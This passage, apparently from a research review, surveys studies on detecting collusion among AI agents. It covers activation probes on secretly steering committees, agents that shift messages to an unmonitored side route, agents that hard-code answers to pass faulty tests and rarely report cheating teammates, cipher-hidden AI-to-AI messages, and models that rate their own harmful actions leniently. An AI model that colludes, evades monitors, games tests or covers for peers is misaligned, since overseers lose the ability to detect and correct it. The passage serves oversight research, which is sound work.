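The main experiment used committees of three to eight copies of Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model. The members discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between a fair option and a "target". In 1,000 of the runs, some members had secret instructions to steer the committee towards the target without anyone noticing. Groups of two or more such members also had a private channel. The monitor saw every public message and its writer's activations, but not the prompts or the private channel.

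The first pitfall is scoring a run after the vote. A simple rule that flags any run with a vote for the target scored an AUROC of 0.990 on successful collusion (guessing scores 0.5), but it can't flag anything before the vote. Two language models that judged the public discussion scored 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it.

The second is that a probe can respond to the brief itself. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same brief and refused to follow it. A probe trained by the published method could not tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46), and their version of another published detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. A probe trained on refusers as well separated the two groups perfectly, but this probe's AUROC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the brief and private messages from the model's input text. It also flagged 59% of the runs in which agents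 had the brief but did nothing about it. The probe was therefore mostly detecting that an agent had been told to collude, and much less what the agent had decided to do.

The third pitfall is comparing probes with monitors that read only the public discussion, which may contain little evidence. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. The table shows the share of all attempts that each monitor caught before the vote at a 1% false-positive rate:

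| Monitor | Attempts caught |
| --- | --- |
| Published probe method | 6% |
| Classifier using the option each member argued for | 5% |
| Better of the two language-model judges | 25% |
| Probe trained with refusers | 86% |
| Probe trained on agents' own choices | 45% |

Mohsin and Rahman treat the 5% as the upper limit for monitors that read the public record. But the judge's 25% suggests that wording and tone contain further evidence, so a more capable judge might do better still.

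The last probe was trained on agents that all received the same brief and could choose whether to follow it, so the probe had to learn something about the choice. It still had an AUROC of 0.73 after the brief was removed. More training examples did not improve it.

Pooling the agents' scores helped to identify the colluders but not to detect collusion. One method considers every possible set of suspects, C, and calculates

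(average score in C − average score outside C) / √(1/|C| + 1/|rest|)

where |C| and |rest| are the numbers of agents in and outside the set. If five agents score 3, 3, 0, 0 and 0, the result is 3.3 for the first two together, 2.0 for the first alone and 2.2 for the first three, so the method names the first two. On the committees it named exactly the right members, mainly because they were the ones with the brief. But it caught only 76% of attempts, while simply using the highest individual score caught 86%.

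Agents that expected monitoring were harder to catch. With a different method of pooling the scores and an unchanged threshold, the monitor's detection rate fell from 87% to 71% when the researchers told all the agents about it, and to 55% when they also told colluders to evade it. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. None of the agents had been trained against the probe.

The probe may also be the wrong tool when agents collude openly. On another team's recordings of agents that colluded openly without being told to, it did no better than guessing, while a simple classifier based on word counts scored 0.89. The agents in the Hugging Face incident also discussed their plans openly. But a monitor that reads the messages may not be enough. Baltaji and Varshney cite a 2026 study by Kaushik and colleagues in which overseeing agents failed to flag collusion in public channels.

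### Watching only one route

An accurate monitor can also fail if it covers only some of the ways agents communicate. Liu and Xia (2026), in *Monitoring One Channel Is Not Communication Control*, trained pairs of small neural networks. In each pair, a sender saw which of four answers was correct and sent a symbol to a receiver, which had to give that answer. The sender could use a public route or a side route that carried a larger penalty and lost more messages. After the pairs had learned to communicate, a monitor began trying to read the messages, and a pair lost reward when the monitor succeeded. Unlike the other agents in this section, these agents trained against their monitor.

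Liu and Xia ran two batches of 20 pairs, shown here in order:

| Monitoring | Messages using the side route | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14%, 14% | 99%, 97% |
| Up to 95% of public messages and 15% of side messages | 84%, 71% | 91%, 91% |
| Up to 95% of messages on both routes | 27%, 26% | 98%, 99% |

Under partial coverage, the monitor could still read about 90% of the messages it inspected, but the pairs sent it fewer. A supervisor that measured only public traffic would have seen a large fall and could have concluded that the agents had mostly stopped communicating.

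Full coverage removed most of this shift, but the agents kept communicating. A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that a message is worth 0.98 by the public route and 0.80 by the side route after its extra costs, while staying silent and guessing is worth 0.25. Each message the monitor reads costs the pair 0.80:

| Share of messages the monitor reads | Public route | Side route | Silence |
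| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% public, 10% side | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| 80% on both | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

With equal coverage, the side route is no longer worth using, but sending a public message is still better than silence. In a further experiment, Liu and Xia penalised every message on either route by 1.10, and 18 of 20 pairs stopped sending messages. Those pairs' accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, because the task depended on communication. Real teams have the same problem if they need the channel they misuse for their work.

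The networks were far simpler than language models and chose between two routes the researchers had built. An overseer of more capable agents would also have to find routes nobody had planned, like the message board in the Hugging Face incident.

### Whether agents report one another

Agents inside a group may see things that an overseer misses. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested whether agents would report what they saw. The researchers set up 420 teams of three agents running on the same model and a scripted fourth member. Every agent had a coding task in which one test contradicted the instructions, so honest code could not pass all the tests. In a third of the teams, the fourth member posted that it had hard-coded the answer its own faulty test expected, and said that everyone did this. The researchers then checked whether the agents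 mentioned this in their final reports to the user.

| Model | Cheated when the fourth member was silent | Reported the cheating teammate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 90% to 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 87% |
| Five other models | 78% to 100% | 0% to 20% |

The models that reported cheating were the ones that never cheated themselves. If all the agents in a team run the same model, peer reporting may therefore be weakest where cheating is most common. GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the teammate's message, so it had nothing to report. Telling agents that a human auditor would review the team chat made little difference. Overall, 31% reported the teammate with this warning and 29% without it.

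Peers also influenced how often agents cheated. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 78% of runs when its teammate was silent, 98% when the teammate confessed, and 45% when the teammate said it had left the faulty test failing and explained why. Baltaji and Varshney cite a case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which cheating similarly spread among research agents through an open channel, but the channel also let honest agents detect the cheating and organise against it.

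A direct instruction to report works better than the prospect of an audit. *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (Guey, Jahangir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as they looked up facts on a simulated message board where one AI had left a message for another. Some messages asked for something harmful, such as cancelling a booking and hiding the change. When these harmful requests were in plain text, the models told their user about a message for another AI in 16 of 128 sessions. When the user had asked them to report messages for other AI agents, they did so in 127 of 128.

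When a simple letter-substitution cipher disguised the messages, the instruction also raised reporting, by 53 percentage points for harmless messages and 55 for harmful ones. The effect varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Sol went from never reporting to always reporting, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's reporting rose by only 3 and 13 points, largely because its provider's filters blocked most of these sessions. The instruction may have made the models examine the messages more closely as well as more willing to report them. Reporting a stranger's message is also easier than reporting a teammate whose cheating benefits the team.

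Idowu and colleagues propose rewarding agents for reporting. An agent could earn a bounty when an overseer confirms its report, and the first member of a colluding group to confess could escape punishment. Competition authorities already offer companies this kind of leniency. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a price-fixing cartel it belonged to.

A bounty needs a penalty for false reports. If an agent gains b for a confirmed report and loses w for a rejected one, reporting pays when its confidence that a teammate is cheating exceeds

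w / (b + w)

If an overseer offers agents a bounty for correct reports and no penalty for false ones, even the slightest suspicion is worth reporting. If the penalty is three times the bounty, reporting is worthwhile only when the agent is more than 75% sure. This scheme works only if the overseer can check reports reliably, and agents might take turns colluding and confessing to collect the bounties. Such schemes are still largely untested on language-model agents.

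### Leniency towards a model's own work

A supervisor may be too lenient because it is judging its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate identical actions in different settings. In the fairest setting, a user supplied the action in a new conversation. In others, the model rated the action in the same reply that contained it, or in the next reply.

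Models judged their own actions more favourably when they rated them in the same conversation than in a new one. In one coding test, their ratings separated working patches from faulty ones with an AUROC of 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the next reply and 0.89 in the same reply. In another, a model that had followed a malicious instruction hidden in the project was up to five times as likely to approve the resulting code when it reviewed it in the same conversation. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce this bias.

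The bias was strongest when the model had produced the action itself, and much weaker or absent when the researchers inserted another model's work into its earlier replies. A developer who tests a monitor on a fixed set of examples could therefore overestimate how well it will judge its own work.

Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. This is encouraging for overseers that run on the same model as the agents. A separate copy reads the agents' actions as outside material, so it should avoid most of this bias. Other kinds of leniency may remain. Khullar and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues in which models preferred work from their own model family. Khullar and colleagues treat deliberate collusion between a monitor and another copy of itself as a hypothesis from earlier work, and their own results don't depend on it.

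Using models from different developers is one possible remedy. Idowu and colleagues cite work by Keppo and colleagues (2025) in which greater diversity reduced collusion among language-model agents. But diversity did not prevent bad examples from spreading in Ozer and colleagues' experiment. In 60 exploratory teams that mixed three developers' models, 60% of agents cheated when their teammate was silent, and 72% cheated after the confession. Mixing models also doesn't correct the mistakes they share.

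### Logs held by different organisations

If one company runs all three agents in the calendar example, it can compare their transcripts. If three companies run one each, none of them has the evidence that the test disappeared just before the faulty code arrived. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations:

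| Arrangement | Who can act | In the calendar example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One organisation governs every agent | That organisation, acting alone | It can read all three transcripts and restore the test |
| Several organisations share a system under agreed rules | Each controls its own agents, and shared action depends on the rules | The rules would have to require shared logs |
| Agents meet on public infrastructure | No central authority | Each company sees its own agent's innocent transcript |

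Reid and colleagues warn that failures can arise between agents where no single organisation's controls can reach them. The Hugging Face incident was partly an example of this, because Hugging Face could see the intrusion while OpenAI had the transcripts that explained it.

Central logs would help with the second arrangement. Idowu and colleagues want platforms to keep timestamped records of agents' messages, actions and shared memory use by default. In the example, the timestamps alone would show that A's and B's changes came before C's. The companies would still have to agree on who may read the logs, because the logs may contain customers' data or trade secrets. They would also need a stable way to identify agents. A developer can easily copy or slightly modify an agent, so a sanction attached to one version may not carry over to the next.
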